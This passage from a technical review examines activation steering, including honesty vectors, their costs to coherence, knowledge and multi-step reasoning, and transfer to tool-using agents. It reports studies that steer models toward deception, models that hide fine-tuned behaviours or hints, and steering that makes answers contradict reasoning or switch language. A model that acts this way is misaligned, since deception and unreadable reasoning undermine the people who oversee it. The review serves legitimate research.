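Adding a steering vector to an activation changes the activation's length and direction. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and is at right angles to the steering vector. Adding 10 units turns it by 45 degrees and stretches it to 14.1. If the activation's length is 40, the same 10 units turn it by only 14 degrees and stretch it to 41.2. A single coefficient can therefore steer some tokens much more than others. The fixed rule on Qwen3.6-27B, at α = 5, adds about 27 units to every token's activation, whatever its length.

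Steering often turns an activation by a large angle. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) notes that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. To correct for this, the paper uses a second model, trained on ordinary activations, to move each steered activation back towards the normal region, with the aim of preserving its new meaning.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's length and direction in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance, so these concepts are encoded mainly in the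 direction.

The activation's length still affects fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation to the same angle, either by adding as much of the steering vector as necessary and letting the activation grow, or by rotating the activation at constant length. At the largest angle, rotation damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text far more than addition did. Making the rotated activations 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steering task by at most about 2.5 points.

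The researchers suggest that keeping an activation's length fixed leaves too little room for other information. At the largest angle, the activation has a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, so the part unrelated to that direction is 0.71 times the total length. At constant length, an activation that started at right angles to the steering vector therefore loses 29% of its other content. Stretching it by 20% reduces that loss to 14%. However, this explanation doesn't fit all of their results. When they gave every token the same push instead of the same angle, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

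Other methods control the angle directly. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within one plane and leaves other directions unchanged. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes COAST, a rule that keeps the activation's length, sets the cosine to a chosen value and, within those limits, disturbs other features as little as possible. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, angular steering retained 60.5% accuracy on arithmetic, much more than adding a vector to the residual stream, but raised power-seeking only from 1.83 to 2.13. It may therefore have preserved accuracy partly because it steered the model less.

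### How close the tests come to honesty

None of these experiments used an honesty vector. The closest directions were:

| Work | Closest direction | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Lying | Eleven, up to 8 billion parameters | Single completions and web text |
| Bas and Novak | Deception | Llama 3.1 8B | Single answers |
| *Why Steering Works* | Psychopathy and power-seeking | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Single answers |
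| Luo and colleagues | Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 9B | Single prompts |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Truthfulness | Seven, up to 70 billion parameters | Multiple-choice questions and short passages |

The lying vector probably captures a topic as much as a behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built it from texts in which a model defined lying and then made obviously false statements. When they steered with it at extreme strength, the most likely next words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". The curves for lying were also less clean than those for easier concepts such as joy.

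The deception vector is closer to the behaviour that honesty steering targets, but Bas and Novak used it to make the model more deceptive. Reversing the vector might not produce a mirror-image curve. *Why Steering Works* fits separate decay curves for positive and negative coefficients because earlier research found that models often respond more to steering in one direction than in the other.

The truthfulness vectors come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can fail these questions by repeating a popular error that it treats as correct, so a vector that improves the score may change what the model treats as correct without making it more likely to report a failed download.

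## Costs to coherence and knowledge in single replies

Herbster and colleagues made the most detailed measurements with an honesty vector. They tested single replies by Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B on 112 scenarios in eight categories. The scenarios have the same form as those used to extract the vector, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B judged the replies.

### Honesty and coherence at the best settings

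An operating point is the layer, coefficient and token positions that a study settles on. Herbster and colleagues searched every layer and, for each rule, chose the setting with the highest honesty that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. With steering on all tokens, the average ratings were:

| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
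|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Dishonest prompt, fixed-strength | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Dishonest prompt, steer-to-target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Dishonest prompt, steer-to-mirror | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

On Llama, steering restored 55% to 77% of the honesty that the dishonest prompt had removed, and lowered coherence by 5 to 7 points. On Qwen, steering lowered coherence by only 1 or 2 points, but the share of honesty it restored ranged more widely, from 37% with steer-to-mirror to 78% with the fixed rule.

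The coherence scores look reassuring partly because the researchers excluded settings that scored below about 85.5, so the final scores could not have been much worse.

The averages also don't show how unevenly steering damaged the replies. Under the dishonest prompt, the margin of error on Llama's average coherence was 0.3 points without steering and 1.2 to 1.4 points with it, over the same number of scenarios. Coherence therefore varied about four times as much from reply to reply. An equal loss in every reply would not increase the variation, so some replies probably lost almost no coherence while others fell far below 87. Because an agent needs every step to be usable, its worst replies matter more than its average.

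The best coefficients for the two gated rules, 36 and 4, were the largest the researchers tried. Stronger steering might have raised honesty further, but its effect on coherence and knowledge is unknown. The fixed rule was more sensitive to its settings, and small changes in its layer or coefficient made the results much worse.

### Knowledge and everyday instructions

An honesty vector that is left on also affects the model's ordinary work. Herbster and colleagues measured this effect on three benchmarks, using the same operating points. MMLU is a knowledge exam. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to everyday instructions, and a 50% win rate means no loss. In MT-Bench, a judge scores 80 conversations from 1 to 10.

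The table sets the MMLU results beside honesty scores on the MASK benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Llama MMLU | Llama MASK | Qwen MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| Fixed-strength | about 69 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Steer-to-target | 65.8 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 78.9 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

On Llama, steer-to-target scored 5.7 points higher than steer-to-mirror on MASK but 13 points lower on MMLU, a poor tradeoff for an agent that relies on its stored knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered level with steer-to-target and within about 2.5 points with steer-to-mirror. The MASK gains on Llama were largest for questions about known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for questions about statistics.

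On Llama, steer-to-mirror also did best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, keeping both scores close to the unsteered level at every coefficient. Steer-to-target lowered both scores. The fixed rule lowered them at its operating point, and they collapsed at higher coefficients. On Qwen, both gated rules kept the scores close to the unsteered level.

In a separate test on Llama with a vector against toxic language, the fixed rule's AlpacaEval win rate fell steeply, from 37% at α = 1 to 6% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 4. Steer-to-target stayed between 44% and 51% over its whole range, and steer-to-mirror between 49% and 53%.

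None of the rules slowed the model down. Llama took between 60.6 and 61.3 milliseconds per token with steering and 60.9 without.

### Why steer-to-target hurt Llama but not Qwen

Herbster and colleagues attribute steer-to-target's loss on Llama to ordinary text often falling on the dishonest side of the model's threshold, and their other results support this explanation. Steer-to-mirror uses the same threshold at the same layer, so it also changes harmless text in the exam questions, yet it lowered MMLU scores by only about 3 points. The serious damage therefore seems to come from how far steer-to-target moves that text. The large coefficient cannot explain the loss by itself, because steer-to-target also used α = 36 on Qwen and lost almost nothing. With a compassion vector on Llama, steer-to-target lost only 4 points, although it acted at a different layer and with a smaller coefficient,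 24.

A firmer test would lower Llama's threshold and check whether the MMLU score recovers. The researchers report no such test.

### Three broader evaluation suites

Three evaluation suites cover many more steering directions, though none includes an honesty vector. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes one strength per method and tests whether the steering works, leaves other abilities intact and still works when the prompt changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searches for the strongest steering that keeps capability loss within a set limit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and varies the strength where the method allows it.

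| Suite | Main models | Steering targets | Tests of damage | Closest to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Eight behaviours | Four multiple-choice tests | Hallucination vector |
| Raj | Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Seven behaviours | Three multiple-choice tests, then arithmetic, text prediction and written answers | Hallucination vector, also tested on TruthfulQA |
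| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 500 concepts | Eleven measures, both written and multiple-choice | TruthfulQA, only as a side effect |

The method used to extract a vector can greatly affect how much steering lowers test scores. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Ding and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition changed the four test scores by between −0.4 and +1.0 points, averaged over the eight behaviours. A vector from a linear classifier, which is built most like the honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues, lowered reading comprehension by 9.6 points and MMLU by 5.3. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered them by 20.4 and 14.4 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose each method's strength only for its effect on behaviour.

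On Gemma-7B, applying the hallucination vector through contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the target answer from 66% to 80% under normal conditions. When the question was in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, the probability was 49%, or about chance. The model may simply have been unable to read the question.

Raj asked how often an operator can get the intended behaviour from steering and preserve the model's capability. Steering four models towards and away from seven behaviours gave 56 combinations. For each, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour among those whose estimated capability loss stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied separately to MMLU, science questions and common-sense questions, and allowed for statistical uncertainty. Raj then tested the chosen settings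 on new questions.

When the allowed loss was limited to 1 point, only 24 of the 56 combinations had any usable coefficient. On new questions, the behavioural effect held up in 23 of those 24, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 combinations passed both tests, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. An operator who tunes a vector on one set of questions can therefore be fairly confident that its effect will carry over to new ones, but much less confident that the loss will stay within the limit. Raj notes that statistical noise may explain some of the failures at the 1-point limit.

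Yang and colleagues' best activation method by concept score, A-PSR, acts at every layer and learns how strongly to steer each token. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised a judge's rating of the target concept by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the team's eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their full range. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering, though some weak interventions improved other scores. On MMLU, those gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction.

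Unfamiliar prompts made the side effects worse. Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones on Gemma-2-2B. A simple mean-difference vector still produced a gain of 0.31 points, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points. An operator who tunes a vector on chat may also underestimate the damage it does on other text, such as code or tool results.

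### What each measure of damage can miss

Judge ratings of coherence can fail to reflect large losses in knowledge or usefulness. On Llama, the fixed rule and steer-to-mirror both scored 89 for coherence, but one lost 13 points on MMLU and the other about 3. In the toxicity test, the fixed rule at α = 3 had a coherence rating of 90.5, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 6% when the same coefficient was applied three layers later. A coherence judge mainly rates the language, so a fluent answer can score well even if it is much less useful than the unsteered one.

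Judges also disagree with people about as much as people disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues took their judging method from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, which compared it with ratings from five people. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. Small differences in such ratings therefore mean little for a single reply, though averages over many replies are more reliable.

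Herbster and colleagues checked their ratings with a tournament in which the judge picked the better of two replies. The tournament ranked the steering coefficients in nearly the same order as the ratings. Because the same model judged both, it could have missed the same problems each time.

Cross-entropy does not depend on the judge. The researchers gave the unsteered model the honest prompt and each steered reply, and measured how well it predicted the reply's first 50 tokens. A lower value means that the honestly prompted model assigns those tokens a higher probability. On Llama, cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen operating points for the two gated rules, which supports the judge's ratings. On Qwen, it stayed about as high as for unsteered dishonest replies, which conflicts with the judge's rating of the steered replies as more honest.

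Low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Cross-entropy over the first 50 tokens misses any incoherence that appears later in the reply, and it can be low for repetitive text, which is easy for a model to predict.

Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge directly, but the model only has to prefer one option to the others. A disturbance too small to change that preference may still spoil an answer of several hundred tokens. Raj tested this by running the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on tasks outside the three protected exams. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell by an average of 10.2 points, but the test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and the increase in prediction error was closely related to the size of the push relative to the activation.

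These results cast doubt on Ding and colleagues' measurement of almost no loss in performance from contrastive activation addition. Raj used the same extraction method on models including Llama-2-7B-Chat and found losses that multiple-choice exams alone would not have shown.

Multiple-choice tests and written answers can give conflicting results even for the behaviour being steered. On 150 TruthfulQA questions with two options each, steering away from hallucination shifted probability towards the true answer by 4 to 9 percentage points in three of Raj's four models. Raj also had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts about hallucination in writing, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. The average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. The difference is small, and nobody checked this judge against human ratings, but the written answers show no sign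 of the improvement suggested by multiple choice.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusing requests, 7 of 24 replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened to 5 of 24 replies when he steered it towards hallucination. An agent that failed this way would not finish its turn. Raj removed those prompts before judging, so the scores leave out some of the worst failures.

Multiple-choice tests are still useful because they can detect damage that is hard to see in fluent prose. Steer-to-target, for example, lost 16 points on MMLU but had a coherence rating of 87.

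### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Simpler methods may offer the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. Herbster and colleagues cite two works from 2025 that argue this. AxBench found that simple prompts outperform steering. Rowan Wang and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that steering draws out honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning does better.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues also supports prompting. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B on English prompts, with each method at its best setting. A judge gave all three scores on a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

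| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same one-line prompt for every concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear-classifier vector | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

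The tailored prompt had a strong effect with almost no side effects. No activation method achieved a stronger effect without more side effects overall. The researchers checked whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally by trying a million random weightings, and on the 9B model the result held in 99.9% of them. At least one steering method outperformed fine-tuning. A-PSR produced 1.7 times the gain of LoRA with about the same loss of relevance and fluency. The simple vectors, which most resemble honesty vectors, did worst.

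The task suits prompting, though, because the model had to work a concept into its answer and no other instruction told it to leave the concept out. Honesty steering is most useful when something pushes the model to lie. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, an honest prompt alone gave Llama ratings of 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, better than any steering rule achieved against the dishonest prompt. An operator with full control of the prompt should therefore start with an honest prompt. The researchers did not test an honesty instruction alongside the dishonest one, so their results don't show how well prompting would work when something pushes the model to lie.

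Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor record to training data that is too weak or too general, and to badly chosen layers. As evidence, they cite a 60% reduction in the rate of dishonest answers on MASK, compared with the 15% Wang and colleagues achieved with steering. The 60% figure comes from steer-to-target on Llama, which also lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Steer-to-mirror achieved a 47% reduction on Llama, and the three steering rules achieved 35% to 42% on Qwen, still more than double the earlier result. But a comparison between separate papers can't isolate the effects of the data, the layer and the steering rule.

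AuditBench allows a closer comparison, because both steering tools were tested on the same models. In this benchmark, an investigator model tries to uncover a behaviour that a fine-tuned model hides. The investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with the new honesty vector and gated rules, against 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. The original tool did slightly worse than no steering, so the quality of the intervention matters. Because Herbster and colleagues changed both the training data and the steering rule, the result still doesn't show how much each change contributed.

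Some independent evidence supports the point about layers. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model. That is deeper than any layer that Raj or Herbster and colleagues selected after a search, so it may have put steering at a disadvantage. But layer 20 is 48% of the way through the 9B model, well within the usual range, and prompting still outperformed steering there.

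Steering is more clearly useful when the dishonesty comes from the model's weights. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions and lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Applying the original model's honesty vector raised the score to 79.4% with steer-to-target and 74.6% with steer-to-mirror. The wider misbehaviour was harder to undo. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and the two methods lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

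## Costs to multi-step reasoning

A chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering, is a harder test of steering than a short reply. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, whereas an unsteered Qwen3-1.7B writes an average of 5,602 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A hook that steers the model at every generated token therefore acts thousands of times per problem.

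Each step also depends on earlier ones. If a solution needs 40 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 40 correctly 67% of the time. If steering lowers the rate per step to 98%, that figure falls to 45%. Real models do better than this because they notice and fix some of their mistakes, so steering that interferes with self-correction could be especially harmful.

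*ChainSearch* (2026) describes a test of how often to steer. The test used 512 problems from an artificial arithmetic task and vectors meant to make reasoning more correct. Steering before every arithmetic step changed more outcomes than steering once, but mostly for the worse. Steering after the steps as well produced the largest increases in worsened outcomes.

### A direction that suppresses doubt

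The most detailed measurements come from *VERS*, a November 2026 study by Ihor Vitenko. It tests a steering vector that suppresses expressed doubt, not an honesty vector. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, writing words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko wanted to shorten their reasoning by removing checks that don't change the answer.

The direction comes from a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko built the direction in four steps:

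1. Take one correct solution to a competition problem by Qwen3-1.7B, and find the 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph starts with doubt.
2. Generate a description of the activation at each break. The last part of the description predicts what the model will write next.
3. Replace that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues.
4. Turn both descriptions back into activations, and average the differences into a single direction **n** of length one.

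Steering then adds this direction in proportion to the length of the current activation:

**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖**n**

At α = 1, the added steering vector is as long as the activation. The hook adds this vector at layer 20 of 28, only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens. Paragraph breaks make up about 3% to 5% of tokens, so steering every generated token for honesty would mean intervening at least 20 times as often.

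Some of the doubt in the source solution was useful. The model calculated an area of 624, then checked it against the 288 given in the problem. The direction does not distinguish a check like this from a pointless one.

Vitenko also transferred the direction to three larger Qwen3 models using a linear map between the models' activations, and tuned α for each model on separate practice questions.

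### Larger losses on harder problems

Vitenko tested the direction on GSM8K's school arithmetic, on MATH-500 and on 128 problems from mathematics competitions. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with steering | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3% | −0.82 | 45.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 91.2% | −3.05 | 31.3% |
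| Competitions | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Competitions | Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| Competitions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| Competitions | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

MATH-500 grades its problems by difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). Accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points on levels 1 through 5, respectively. Level 5 contains about a quarter of the problems but accounts for roughly 70% of the total loss.

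Larger models did not reliably lose less performance. On the competition problems, the 8B model lost clearly less than the 1.7B model, but the differences between the 1.7B model and the two largest models were within the margin of error.

A low starting score doesn't always mean a large loss from steering. On 322 GSM8K problems that the unsteered 1.7B model got right only 63% of the time, steering lowered accuracy by 0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the other 997, which the model almost always solved, accuracy fell by about one point. Steering can hardly improve a score of 99%, but on problems the model sometimes fails, it can correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones.

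Steering lowered the 8B model's score by 3.2 points on the competition problems but by only 0.1 points on 400 ordinary MATH problems, where the unsteered model scored 97.8%. An operator who tested an honesty vector only on tasks that are easy for the agent could miss a similar loss on harder ones.

The steered solutions also read well. A judge model that wasn't told which solutions were steered assessed 200 pairs of correct MATH-500 solutions as worked examples for students. It accepted 83.5% of the steered solutions and 85.0% of the unsteered ones. Fluency is only a rough guide to accuracy in other steering experiments too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Answers with coherence ratings near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70% to 90%. Incoherence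 is therefore a warning sign, but coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

### Why accuracy fell

Vitenko also steered the 1.7B model with three matched random vectors, at the same strength and the same paragraph breaks. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +0.1 points on the 997 easier GSM8K problems and by 0 to +0.35 points on MATH-500, so the strength of the steering doesn't explain the losses. Vitenko reports no random-vector control for the competition problems, where the losses are largest.

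Steering probably lowers scores by removing useful checks, since a word ban that also removes them lowered scores on the competition problems by similar amounts. The ban prevented the model from opening a paragraph with words such as "Wait" or "But" at the places where steering would have acted, but it did not edit the activations. The 1.7B model lost 6.5 points with the ban and 7.0 with steering, and the 8B model lost 2.6 and 3.2. Vitenko is more cautious, and notes that the experiments don't separate this cause from other effects of steering.

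Episodes of doubt are rarely useful. In 1,000 unsteered solutions, Vitenko made the model state its current answer before and after each of 43,539 such episodes. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. In most of the rest, the answer was wrong both before and after. On hard MATH problems, steering reduced useful episodes from 0.74 to 0.12 per solution and redundant ones from 21 to 1.3.

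Vitenko tried to preserve the useful checks by rebuilding the direction from redundant doubt alone. The new direction was nearly identical to one built from useful doubt, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and steering with it reduced accuracy about as much as steering with the original. The activations contain some information about which checks are useful, but this direction can't separate useful checks from redundant ones.

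Halving the steering strength α in the 1.7B model reduced the loss by about half on the 400 MATH problems, from 3.1 to 1.6 points, but by only a fifth on the competition problems, from 7.0 to 5.6 points.

If most of the damage comes from lost checks, the size of these losses can't be used to estimate the losses from an honesty vector. Those would depend on whether the vector makes a model check its work more or less, which is an open question. An operator could get a first answer by counting expressions of doubt in solutions to the same problems with and without the vector.

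Some steering directions improve reasoning. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering guided by the model's uncertainty made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct more accurate on GSM8K and common-sense questions at a broad range of steering strengths. Accuracy began to fall only at the highest strength tested.

But a vector that improves one kind of reasoning can impair another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors built from a model's failures on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Steering with them reduced accuracy to 35.4% on similar questions that the model had answered correctly at least 95% of the time. The paper tests for vectors that push the model towards one answer, whatever the question. An honesty vector could have a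 similar fault if it made the model more likely to report a failure whether or not one had occurred.

### Language switching and loops

Under strong steering (α = 1), the 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems. The word ban could have the same effect. In one example, the model could no longer write "Wait" and continued its checks in Chinese. Vitenko counted only English words of doubt, so steering may have removed fewer checks than the count suggests. In an agent, a change of language could make the reasoning harder to monitor and could spread to tool arguments or reports.

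The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, produced loops. Vitenko used a steering coefficient of α = 1.5 for this model. At α = 2, 39% of its attempts ran to the token limit, which counts as a wrong answer, so a coefficient only slightly above the useful one severely hurt performance.

An honesty vector might act more like the reverse of this direction, because honest answers often admit uncertainty. Vitenko tested the reversed direction on 400 problems, almost all from GSM8K:

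| α, reversed direction | Doubt paragraphs per solution | Increase in length | At token limit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.7 | – | 0.75% | – |
| 0.25 | 53.2 | 35% | 1.25% | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 79.6 | 73% | 4% | −1.4 |
| 1 | 223.2 | 230% | 55% | −5.0 |

Only the loss at α = 1 is statistically clear. An honesty vector that encouraged doubt might therefore make an agent use more time and tokens well before it noticeably reduced accuracy.

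### Poor transfer to a reasoning-distilled model

A steering vector that works in a chat model may have hardly any effect in a reasoning model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two have the same architecture, but the second is distilled, meaning its developers trained it on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The steering direction came from a classifier for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability.

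Liu and Sreedhar steered both models on the three types of question where they were most vulnerable. In the chat model, the share of answers that showed the bias rose steadily from 31% at α = +5 to 69% at α = −5, and no output was incoherent. In the distilled model, they tried four layers and found only small, irregular changes. At layer 31, for example, the share varied by 5 percentage points over the range of α.

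A classifier could still detect the bias in the distilled model's activations, but detecting a trait well did not mean steering it well, as with the directions Sadeghi and Becker compared. A gated honesty rule could therefore flag the right tokens in a reasoning model and still barely change its answers.

Vitenko's direction had strong effects in four reasoning models, so the failure is not general. Vitenko took the direction from activations in the middle of a chain of thought and scaled each push in proportion to the activation's length. Liu and Sreedhar took theirs from activations before the model began to write and added it at a fixed size. They note that calibrated steering, or steering at more layers, might still work.

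### Constant and decaying steering

Reducing the coefficient as the text grows is one way to limit damage to later steps. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared constant with decaying steering on arithmetic word problems. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in versions without instruction training. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and represented a feature linked with reasoning. The coefficient at step t is:

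α_t = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here α is the starting coefficient, and ω and k control how quickly it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the coefficient is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second and 50 at the third, and is below 2 after ten steps.

A constant coefficient of 600 made the 2B model repeat "Since Since Since". At 200, the model kept some accuracy but did worse than with decay. In the 9B model, fast decay also worked better than slow decay. The best results came at k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on another set of word problems.

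The gains seem to come mostly from the first word. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where Xie counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output.

| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One added word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

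*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) supports this reading with a different type of vector, trained to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the last layer, the vectors worked largely by making responses more likely to open with words such as "To" and "Step". Adding such a word by hand recovered much of the gain in Qwen and a smaller part in Llama.

A decaying schedule therefore suits behaviour that the opening words determine, such as whether to work step by step, but honesty often depends on a later decision. An agent might plan honestly and then, 2,000 tokens into its reasoning, consider whether to report a failed download. By then, a schedule like Xie's would have reduced the steering to almost nothing. Linear decay over a longer stretch, one of the options in *One Token Can Be Enough*, would keep the steering stronger at that point but would also steer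 more of the reasoning.

### Deception and disclosure in reasoning models

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, steered Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B along directions for deception and honesty. They claim their method maintains "core reasoning abilities", but they report no accuracy benchmark or coherence score, so their results can't be used to estimate how steering affected either.

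There are some signs that steering has side effects. In one experiment, researchers added a deception vector at layers 39 to 55 while the model answered yes-or-no questions about facts. The rate of lies rose from 0 to 40%, and the share of responses that broke the required format rose from 0 to 8%. The steered model also kept returning to the question of whether to lie. In one case it reasoned that Malawi is a country and that it had to answer "Yes", but then answered "No". Steering can therefore make a model's answer contradict its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning.

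In the other experiment, the model played professionals with something to hide, such as a contractor who ignores load-bearing requirements. An honesty vector at a strength of 16 lowered the average deception score from 0.70 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An instruction to be honest lowered it further, to 0.53. Wang and colleagues chose the strength by trial and error to keep the text coherent, but published no measurements from those trials.

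The closest measurement of how steering with an honesty-like direction affects accuracy comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them. To build the steering vector, the researchers took the average activations of reasoning that mentioned the hint and subtracted the average for reasoning that didn't. They added this vector at every generated token.

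Steering reliably increased disclosure only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. On MMLU questions, the share of its reasoning that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among the answers that followed the hint, the share that hid it fell from 31% to 5%. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed, and Qwen-3.5 9B changed only slightly.

Accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. The largest loss was 7 points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, which was also where steering increased disclosure most. With 129 to 165 questions per setting, 7 points is about ten questions, so this could be chance. Still, the many settings with little or no loss are limited evidence that effective steering preserves accuracy, because in most of them steering barely changed the model's behaviour.

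Steering also raised the share of reasoning that looped, repeated itself or became incoherent by 2 to 3 points on average, and by 8 points in the worst case. Part of this increase may come from the study's design. Nguyen and colleagues kept only questions on which the unsteered reasoning had none of these faults, so any change to the text, even from a random vector, could only add to the count. They report no random-vector control for this measure.

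Mentioning a hint is a narrow form of honesty, and these questions need less reasoning than a competition problem or a long agent task. The researchers also tried only three coefficients, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, with similar effects on disclosure at each, so the results don't show how strong steering must be to seriously harm performance. Herbster and colleagues used vectors that target honesty more directly, but none of their capability benchmarks isolates multi-step reasoning. Testing those vectors on MATH-500 and competition problems, alongside matched random vectors, would give the first direct estimate of how much honesty steering impairs multi-step reasoning.

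## How a coefficient set in chat behaves in a tool-using agent

The operating points described so far come from single replies. An agent reads a longer prompt, writes in a stricter format and receives tool results, and any of these could make the same coefficient act more or less strongly. Pinto (2026) tested this in *Present but Rescaled* by giving models the same requests as plain chat and as tool-using episodes. A revised version, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, later replaced this July 2026 paper, dropped its main summary measure and added new experiments. The results show how much a coefficient's effect can change between chat and agent, but not how much it would change for honesty, because neither version tested an honesty vector.

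### The same request in chat and in an agent

Pinto's agents used ReAct, a format in which the model writes a thought, chooses an action such as a tool call, and then reads the result as an observation. The chat and agent prompts differed only in the text around each request. The ReAct wrapper added 144 tokens for most models, which made the agent prompts 3.3 to 5.1 times as long as the chat prompts.

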